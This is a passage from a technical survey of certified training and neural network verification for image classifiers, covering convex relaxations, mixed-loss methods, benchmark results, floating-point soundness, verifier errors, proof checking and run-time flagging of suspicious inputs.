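- Wong and Kolter's fixed slope is (1 + w)/2, and the bound comes to (1 + w²)/2. It has no jump, but it dips to 0.5 at w = 0.

CROWN's bound is flat just before it jumps, so the gradient contains no information about the jump. A training step can then move the network into a region where the gradients lead to worse weights. In a large network, such a jump is possible at every neuron.

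The curve (1 + w²)/2 is an example of what Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. The slope and the bound l both depend on w, so multiplying them gives a square. Such products accumulate in deeper networks. To measure this, the group shifted the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and wrote the resulting bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. For the box, the bounds stay piecewise linear. For CROWN and for Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the group's formula gives a worst-case degree of 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons per layer. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

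The five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that jumps are the cause. A more controlled experiment in the same work supports this explanation. Jovanović and colleagues took the box relaxation and widened every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU, which lowered certified accuracy on MNIST to 80.0%. They then widened the intervals by amounts that were never larger than 1 but jumped many times as the bounds changed. This version reached only 57.0%, even though it is strictly tighter. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, slightly better than the one with none, so a few jumps do little harm. They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but removing one fault usually made another worse, and no repaired version beat the box.

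### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sensitivity in the loss are why tight relaxations train poorly, removing them should let tight relaxations outperform looser ones. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* tests this. The method minimises the average loss over small random Gaussian changes to the weights, rather than the loss at the current weights. This average is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss jumps.

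Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so the method estimates it. One version draws 256 random changes to the weights, in opposite pairs, and moves towards the changes that lowered the loss. It needs no gradients, but it takes a lot of computation. The table gives certified accuracy for a small convolutional network, with the same complete verifier throughout:

| Dataset and ε | Box, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | CROWN, smoothed loss |
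|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

Smoothed CROWN training does better than ordinary box training at the small radii but worse at the large ones, and for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 smoothing didn't help CROWN at all. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the smoothed runs started from a network already trained on PGD examples. But when both methods used a smoothed loss, CROWN training did better than box training in all four settings, which reverses the usual order.

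A faster version averages the gradients at just two randomly changed sets of weights. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, it raised the certified accuracy of CROWN training from 53.16% to 54.91%. Box training reached only 45.36% on that network, so the puzzle is less general than the MNIST table suggests. The smoothing results support the explanation by jumps and sensitivity but don't show that it is complete, and the results at large radii suggest that something else matters there. Large balls may require the strong restraint that box training puts on the weights.

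### Mixing an attack with a box

The main drawback of box training is that keeping the intervals narrow takes away much of a network's capacity to fit the data. The methods that now dominate use the box bound for only part of the loss and compute the rest on adversarial examples found by an attack.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, shrinks the region that the box has to cover:

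1. Run PGD to find a harmful input in the ball.
2. Place a small cube of radius τε around it, with τ between 0 and 1, shifting the cube if needed so that it stays inside the ball.
3. Propagate intervals for the small cube and compute the loss from the resulting margins.

MTL-IBP, from a 2024 paper by De Palma and colleagues, leaves the region alone and averages two losses:

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_box

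L_attack is the loss at the input that PGD finds, and L_box is the robust loss with box bounds in place of J. As τ or α rises from 0 to 1, both methods move smoothly from adversarial training to pure box training.

For settings between these ends, the training loss is no longer a bound on the worst loss. For example, the toy network from the first section has f_A = 1 and f_B = max(0, 20x − 18) on the ball from −1 to 1. PGD that starts at 0.3 gets stuck there with a margin of 1, while the box gives the true minimum margin of −1, so the worst loss is ln(1 + e), about 1.31.

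With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.41, a weighted average of an attack loss of 0.31 and a box loss of 1.31. SABR with τ = 0.1 computes its loss only over inputs from 0.2 to 0.4, where the neuron is always off, and gets 0.31. Both values are far below the true worst loss, so a low training loss under either method doesn't prove that the loss is low throughout the ball.

Certificates remain valid when a network is trained with a mixed loss, because the verifier computes new bounds over the entire ball from the finished weights and never uses the training loss. The proof holds however the weights were chosen. But with a mixed loss, there is no longer any assurance during training that a certificate will exist at the end.

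Training that relies less on interval bounds makes the network harder to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, list two published figures for one MTL-IBP configuration on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. A verifier without splitting certified 51.35% of the test images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, where MTL-IBP relies more on interval bounds, the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%.

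Mixed losses have kept box bounds central to the field. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) even uses them to train small sequence models. Smoothed CROWN training beat MTL-IBP by 59.34% to 56.36% on a wide five-layer network for CIFAR-10. But MTL-IBP reached 63.24% on the larger seven-layer network that most studies use, where finding CROWN bounds at every training step requires too much computation.

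### Learning from a network that can't be certified

Networks trained on PGD examples have much better clean accuracy than certifiable ones. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to certifiable networks. Each trains a teacher on PGD examples and then trains a student of the same design to imitate it, with a box bound to keep the student certifiable.

De Palma's CC-DIST trains a student network to make its last hidden layer resemble a teacher's. It starts from CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP but averages the margins instead of the losses. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, imitating the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Both gains exceed the variation between runs. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point and certified accuracy barely changed.

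Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the two networks' class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

L = (1 − α)·KL(teacher at x, student at x_adv) + α·L_box

where x_adv is the input that PGD finds against the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student thus learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

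In the attack part of the loss, the divergence reaches its minimum at a finite margin, whereas cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits apart because it always falls as the margin grows. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the best margin between them is ln 8, about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother, though they don't test this separately.

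The students can be certified, but on each of five teachers, a verifier failed to certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds per image. When Melis and colleagues lowered α, the weight on the box, for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, clean accuracy rose steadily. Certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, so some weight on the box is essential, but more than a little lowers both kinds of accuracy.

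### Clean and certified accuracy in 2026

The table lists recent results, with clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy in each cell. Kaulen and colleagues retuned box training, SABR and MTL-IBP and list two configurations for each, of which the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The CC-DIST and AD-CERT figures come from their own papers, and the SortNet figures are as quoted by Melis and colleagues. SortNet is a different kind of network, designed so that its outputs cannot change faster than its inputs.

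| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-DIST | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
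| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

Kaulen's standard seven-layer network for the 2026 competition has 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy, ahead of every entry in the first column. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, which is easier, certified error has fallen from 5.82% (Wong and Kolter) to 1.47% (AD-CERT). CC-DIST certifies only 14.12% of 64 × 64-pixel photographs from the full ImageNet collection at ε = 1/255.

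At 8/255, nearly two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images have no certificate, and better verifiers would hardly change that. CC-DIST's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.40%, just over one percentage point above its certified accuracy, so almost all of the uncertified images are ones the network misclassifies or an attack can flip. At 2/255 the gap is about 6 points, which leaves more room for a better verifier to certify more images.

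Certified training also lowers clean accuracy much more at 8/255 than at 2/255. De Palma's teacher has a clean accuracy of 78.16% and the student 55.13% at 8/255, compared with 88.23% and 81.55% at 2/255. SortNet leads by about 5 points in certified accuracy at 8/255 with similar clean accuracy, so higher certified accuracy is possible on this task. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at this radius.

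### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Tables like this one compare methods at one setting each, but a method's results can vary widely with its settings. Raising α, for example, usually raises certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. An author who chooses the setting for a new method but copies a poorly tuned one for an old method can easily report an improvement that is only due to tuning.

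Kaulen and colleagues compared training methods by their whole trade-off curves between clean and certified accuracy. For each method and benchmark, they ran an automated search over 300 training runs, varying the learning rate, the schedule for ε, the strength of the attack and other settings. They then kept every configuration that no other beat on both accuracies, a set called a Pareto front.

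This search improved older methods. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, reached 48.25% clean and 32.59% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that used the same seven-layer network. Kaulen and colleagues found a CROWN-IBP configuration that reached 52.47% and 34.41%. At this radius, all four methods in the study, including plain box training, contribute to the combined front, and the differences between them are small. Box training's certified accuracy of 35.35% is slightly higher than MTL-IBP's 35.27%, but its clean accuracy is 3 points lower. The curves also nearly coincide on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

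At smaller radii, certified training has improved since 2018. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP beat the tuned box by more than 10 points of clean accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP certified 26.09% and SABR 20.46% in their original papers. After tuning, MTL-IBP leads by less than 2 points, and SABR is the better choice for someone who cares more about clean accuracy.

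Differences in tuning and set-up also make the newest results hard to compare. Melis and colleagues present AD-CERT's 28.19% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet as the best so far, against 27.73% for MTL-IBP, but the retuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.67%. A similar search might raise AD-CERT too. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings and their own teacher, it certified 59.80% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, almost 5 points below De Palma's result. The different set-up thus changed CC-DIST's result by far more than the half point or so that separates the best methods.

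Many of these figures are also too high. Researchers commonly choose their settings based on results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their numbers comparable, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every curve from the repeated search lay below the one tuned on the test set.

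## What a certificate proves about a classifier

A certificate for an input x proves that the function the verifier analysed assigns the same class to every point in the perturbation ball around x. It doesn't prove that this class is correct, because the calculation doesn't use the true label.

A classifier can have certificates for many inputs that it misclassifies. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified a network for HIGGS, a two-class particle physics dataset. Of 500,000 test inputs, 82.88% had a certificate, but the network classified only 71.91% correctly. Certified accuracy, which counts only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified, was 62.69%, so about one input in five had a certificate for the wrong class.

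Suppose x is certified and correctly classified. The conclusion that an attacker can't make the deployed classifier err on it still needs four premises:

1. Every change the attacker can make stays inside the ball.
2. The correct answer is the same throughout the ball.
3. The deployed program computes the function that the verifier analysed.
4. The verifier made no mistake.

A claim about the classifier in general, rather than about one test image, also requires that the share of inputs that can be certified be the same for new inputs as for the test set.

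### Changes outside the ball

An attacker can change an image in ways that the ℓ∞ ball leaves out. Wong and Kolter mention specially made glasses that fooled face recognition software, and simple rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel can change pixels at its edges by as much as 1, ten times the limit when ε = 0.1. A sticker can completely change the pixels it covers and leave the rest unchanged.

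A verifier can cover many such changes if someone describes them as the output of a function with a few parameters. This function becomes the first part of the network, and the verifier checks a range of parameter values instead of a ball of images.

In the running example, suppose the attacker can only change the brightness, by adding the same number t, between −0.4 and 0.4, to both inputs. Starting from (0, 0), the second neuron receives t − t = 0 and stays off. The first receives 2t, and its triangle limits its output to t + 0.4, which is at most 0.8. The margin 1 − h₁ − h₂ is therefore at least 0.2, which certifies class A. The same relaxation was inconclusive for the full ball with ε = 0.4, which also contains changes that move the two inputs in different directions.

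Rotations and similar distortions are harder, because pixel values don't depend linearly on the angle. One solution is to learn the perturbation set. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of competition problems that puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier. This network takes an image and a short list of numbers and produces a sheared version of the image. The verifier must prove that the classifier labels the sheared image correctly for every list of numbers in a small ball.

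Two other problem sets in the 2025 competition start from real variation and enclose it in a box. One covers an indoor camera that moves or turns by a tiny amount, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree, and limits each pixel to the range of values it takes during the movement. The other covers text. Its designers automatically reworded sentences, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box around all versions of a sentence.

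These sets only partly answer the objection. A certificate over a learned set covers the images that the generative network can produce, but someone still has to show that these include real distortions. In the text problems, a rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, in which case the certificate doesn't cover it.

### Changes that alter the correct answer

A large enough ball around an image of a 3 also contains images of a 5. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into an image of another class. If the classifier is right about x and a verifier certifies x for an ε larger than ε*, the certificate proves that the classifier is wrong about some other image in the ball.

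Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that changes within radii commonly used for MNIST can alter the digit a person reads. Their automated method used the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, to guide each change. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21% of images and the manual one on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

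The group then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 images altered by hand. The certificates were mathematically correct, but many covered images that people no longer read as the same digit.

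Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. On images altered at ε = 0.3 that people now labeled differently, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained on PGD examples at the same ε never did. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for an ε below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network on these images. Adding shifted and rotated images to the training data helped, but the robust networks still did worse than the ordinary one.

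One reply to this objection is to choose a smaller ε. On CIFAR-10, certified training usually uses a radius of 2/255 or 8/255, which is smaller than the changes of about 25/255 that Tramèr and colleagues cite as fooling human labellers. For now, the objection mainly concerns MNIST at large radii, where certified training has been most successful.

A smaller ε doesn't remove the mismatch, though. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same Euclidean distance as barely visible random noise, so any ball big enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple. A better measure of distance would help, but they prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place an image closer to images of its own class than to any others, so with one labelled example of each class, one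 could classify every image correctly by choosing the nearest example.

### Rounding in the deployed program

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits to store. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. The order of additions depends on the hardware and the software library, so the same network can produce slightly different logits for the same input on different machines.

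These differences can flip a decision when the smallest margin is barely above zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases using the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened test images until the verifier would only just certify them, found an input in the ball with almost the lowest margin, and made tiny random changes to it. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing a convolution, and in 82 of the 320 cases the real program gave a different class, which the verifier had ruled out. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

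Jia and Rinard argue that no fixed safety margin, such as verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, is guaranteed to be enough, because the size of the rounding error depends on the network. Loose verifiers do happen to have some slack. In the experiment, CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions.

Murray tested whether such slack is enough, using a loose but very fast certifier. It computes a number L such that the margin between two classes never changes by more than L times the Euclidean distance between two inputs. If every margin at x exceeds Lε, no input within distance ε of x can flip the classification. The certifier was formally proved correct and used exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself.

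All three image classifiers in the test had false certificates, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, an attack found no flip for any certified test image. Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the total.

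Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the supplier of a network can make its behaviour depend on the machine that runs it. None of the verifiers they tested covered every deployment. Some round their bounds outwards, which keeps the bounds valid for the real-valued function but not for every order in which a program might add the numbers.

Rounding therefore matters little to people who trained the network themselves and apply it to ordinary inputs, but it is a serious concern for anyone who relies on a certificate to accept a network from a stranger.

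To account for rounding error, Murray bounds it over the whole ball and requires the margin to exceed that bound as well. The check takes a few milliseconds per input. It lowered the share of images certified from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a higher-precision run of itself tightened the error bound and raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and the order of operations in deployment, so that a verifier can follow exactly the same steps.

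A third approach is to verify the program code directly, which can expose faults that don't exist in the mathematics. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but its 32-bit version gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at x = 15.000003. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, so this approach isn't ready for classifiers of realistic size.

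### Mistakes by the verifier

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs, even if its method is sound. *DelBugV* (2023), which describes a tool for tracking down such bugs, gives a simple way to tell which verifier is wrong when one reports a flip and another reports that none exists. The test is to run the network on the reported input. If the class changes, the verifier that answered "safe" is wrong. Otherwise, the one that reported the flip is wrong.

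The verification competition has repeatedly found wrong answers, but its counts of them are not fully reliable. In 2021 tools didn't have to supply the input behind a reported flip, so the organisers treated a tool's answer as wrong if it disagreed with all the others. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) acknowledges that such an answer may have been right. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists 41 penalties for one tool on a single set of problems. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that two tools lost points mainly because they wrote their results in a slightly different format.

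Rounding also affects the counts. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that flipped the decision on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice. When a flip had to work exactly on the organisers' machine, three tools had a total of 62 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. When the organisers allowed an error of one millionth, the total rose to 495 across five tools, because they accepted more flips and these contradicted more "safe" answers. SobolBox accounted for 437 of the 495, while α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

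Since 2026, a flip that depends on a small tolerance in the output still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's "safe" answer. Ladner and colleagues point out that such a tolerance changes the problem, so "safe" and "flip" can both be correct answers to slightly different questions.

A wrong "safe" answer can also go unnoticed if no other tool finds the flip. The SAT ReLU problems can expose a faulty verifier because their designer built them from formulas with known answers, but they can't confirm the verifier's answer on a different network.

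The stronger remedy is to make the verifier output a proof that another program can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that researchers chose this route because a mature verifier is so complex that proving it correct would be close to infeasible, whereas checking one of its proofs is much simpler.

The running example at ε = 0.4 shows what such a proof contains. Branch and bound divided the ball into three cases, and in each one a flip would require h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first neuron is off, so h₁ = 0. The other constraints include

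h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.4, x₁ ≤ 0.4, −x₂ ≤ 0.4.

Adding the first inequality to half of each of the other two gives h₂ ≤ 0.8, which contradicts h₂ ≥ 1. The weights 1, ½ and ½ therefore prove that this case has no solution. By the Farkas lemma, such weights exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, so the other two cases have them too.

The checker confirms that the three cases cover the whole ball and that the weights produce a contradiction in each. It also needs a proof of the bounds −0.8 and 0.8 used to construct the triangle, which follow from the limits on x₁ and x₂ in the same way. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found its weights.

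*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that outputs proofs of this kind. If a rounding error has led the verifier to wrongly answer "safe", the proof check fails at the affected case and the user gets a warning. The proofs can be very long for hard problems.

The checker now has to be trustworthy, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) stresses. The first checker for the Marabou verifier was a C++ program using floating-point arithmetic, so it raised the same doubts as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including their use of the Farkas lemma. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates*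 (2025) proposes a format in which every weight is an exact fraction, so the checker never rounds.

Kaulen and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but the 2026 rules still accept a "safe" answer without a proof. Even a correctly checked proof is about the real-valued function, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program.

### From the test set to new inputs

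Certified accuracy is a share of a particular set of test images. If these are a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive, before any attack, ordinary sampling theory shows how far the share can be trusted. For a share p among n images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Murray's MNIST network had correct, certified predictions for 95.40% of 10,000 images, which gives an interval from 95.0% to 95.8%. For the 500,000 HIGGS inputs, the figure was 62.69%, and the interval extends only 0.13 percentage points to either side.

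Small samples support much weaker conclusions. A verifier certified none of ten test images for each of the teacher networks that Melis and colleagues used. If it could certify 26% of all test images for a network, it would still fail on all ten in a random sample about 5% of the time, so ten failures can't rule out a share that large.

The formula also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network, although researchers often do. It doesn't apply if the deployed classifier receives a different kind of image, such as photographs from another camera. Certificates on the training images are even weaker evidence about new images, because training adjusted the weights to produce those certificates. Wong and Kolter don't offer a theoretical guarantee that robustness on the training images carries over to new ones.

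Even if the share of images with correct, certified predictions is reliable, it doesn't show which new inputs are safe. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will look among the 4.6% of MNIST images that lack such a prediction.

### Flagging suspicious inputs at run time

A deployed classifier can run the verifier on each input it receives. The true label is unknown at that point, as is whether someone has altered the input, but certifying the predicted class requires neither piece of information. Wong and Kolter propose accepting the prediction if the verifier certifies the ball of radius ε around the received input, and flagging the input otherwise.

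Let x be the original input and x′ the altered input that the classifier receives. If the classifier labels x correctly, the rule detects every attack of size ε or less that turns x into x′.

1. Distance is the same in both directions. If x′ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x′, so the ball around x′ contains x.
2. If the verifier certifies the ball around x′, every input in it gets the same class, including x.
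3. The classifier therefore gives x′ the same class as x. That class was right for x, so the attack has failed to change the decision.

If an attack changes the decision, x′ therefore cannot have a certificate, so the rule flags x′ even when x is unknown.

In the running example, ε = 0.2. Near the horizontal axis, the network predicts A where x₁ is below 0.5 and B where it is above 0.5.

| Original | Received | Range of x₁ in the tested ball | Result |
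|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0 to 0.4 | Accepted as A, which is right |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.4 to 0.8 | Flagged, and the attack fails |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.2 to 0.6 | Flagged, although nobody altered it |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.6 to 1 | Accepted as B, which is wrong |

The third row is a false alarm. The input is harmless, but it lies within 0.2 of the decision boundary, so even an exact verifier must flag it. Other false alarms come from loose bounds. For example, with ε = 0.4, the triangle relaxation flags (0, 0), which a complete verifier would accept.

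The rate of false alarms on unaltered inputs follows from the certified figures. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network misclassified 1.80% of the test images and had a certified error of 5.82%. The rule therefore flags at least 4.02% of the unaltered images, and up to 5.82% if no misclassified image has a certificate. With Murray's certifier, which uses Euclidean balls, the rule would flag about 4% of unaltered MNIST images but 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which is too many for most uses.

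An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose, perhaps to overload the people who review flagged inputs. Suppose the original is (0.2, 0), which is 0.3 from the boundary and passes the test. A change of 0.2 moves it to (0.4, 0), where the prediction is still right but the rule flags the input. An exact verifier is sure to accept every altered version only if the original is more than 2ε from the boundary.

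The last row of the table shows an attack that goes undetected. The change has size 0.4, twice the limit, and moves the input so far past the boundary that the whole ball around it belongs to B. Raising ε to 0.4 would catch this attack, but it would also flag every unaltered input within 0.4 of the boundary. The rule also gives no protection when the classifier was already wrong about the original input, because a wrong prediction can have a certificate too.
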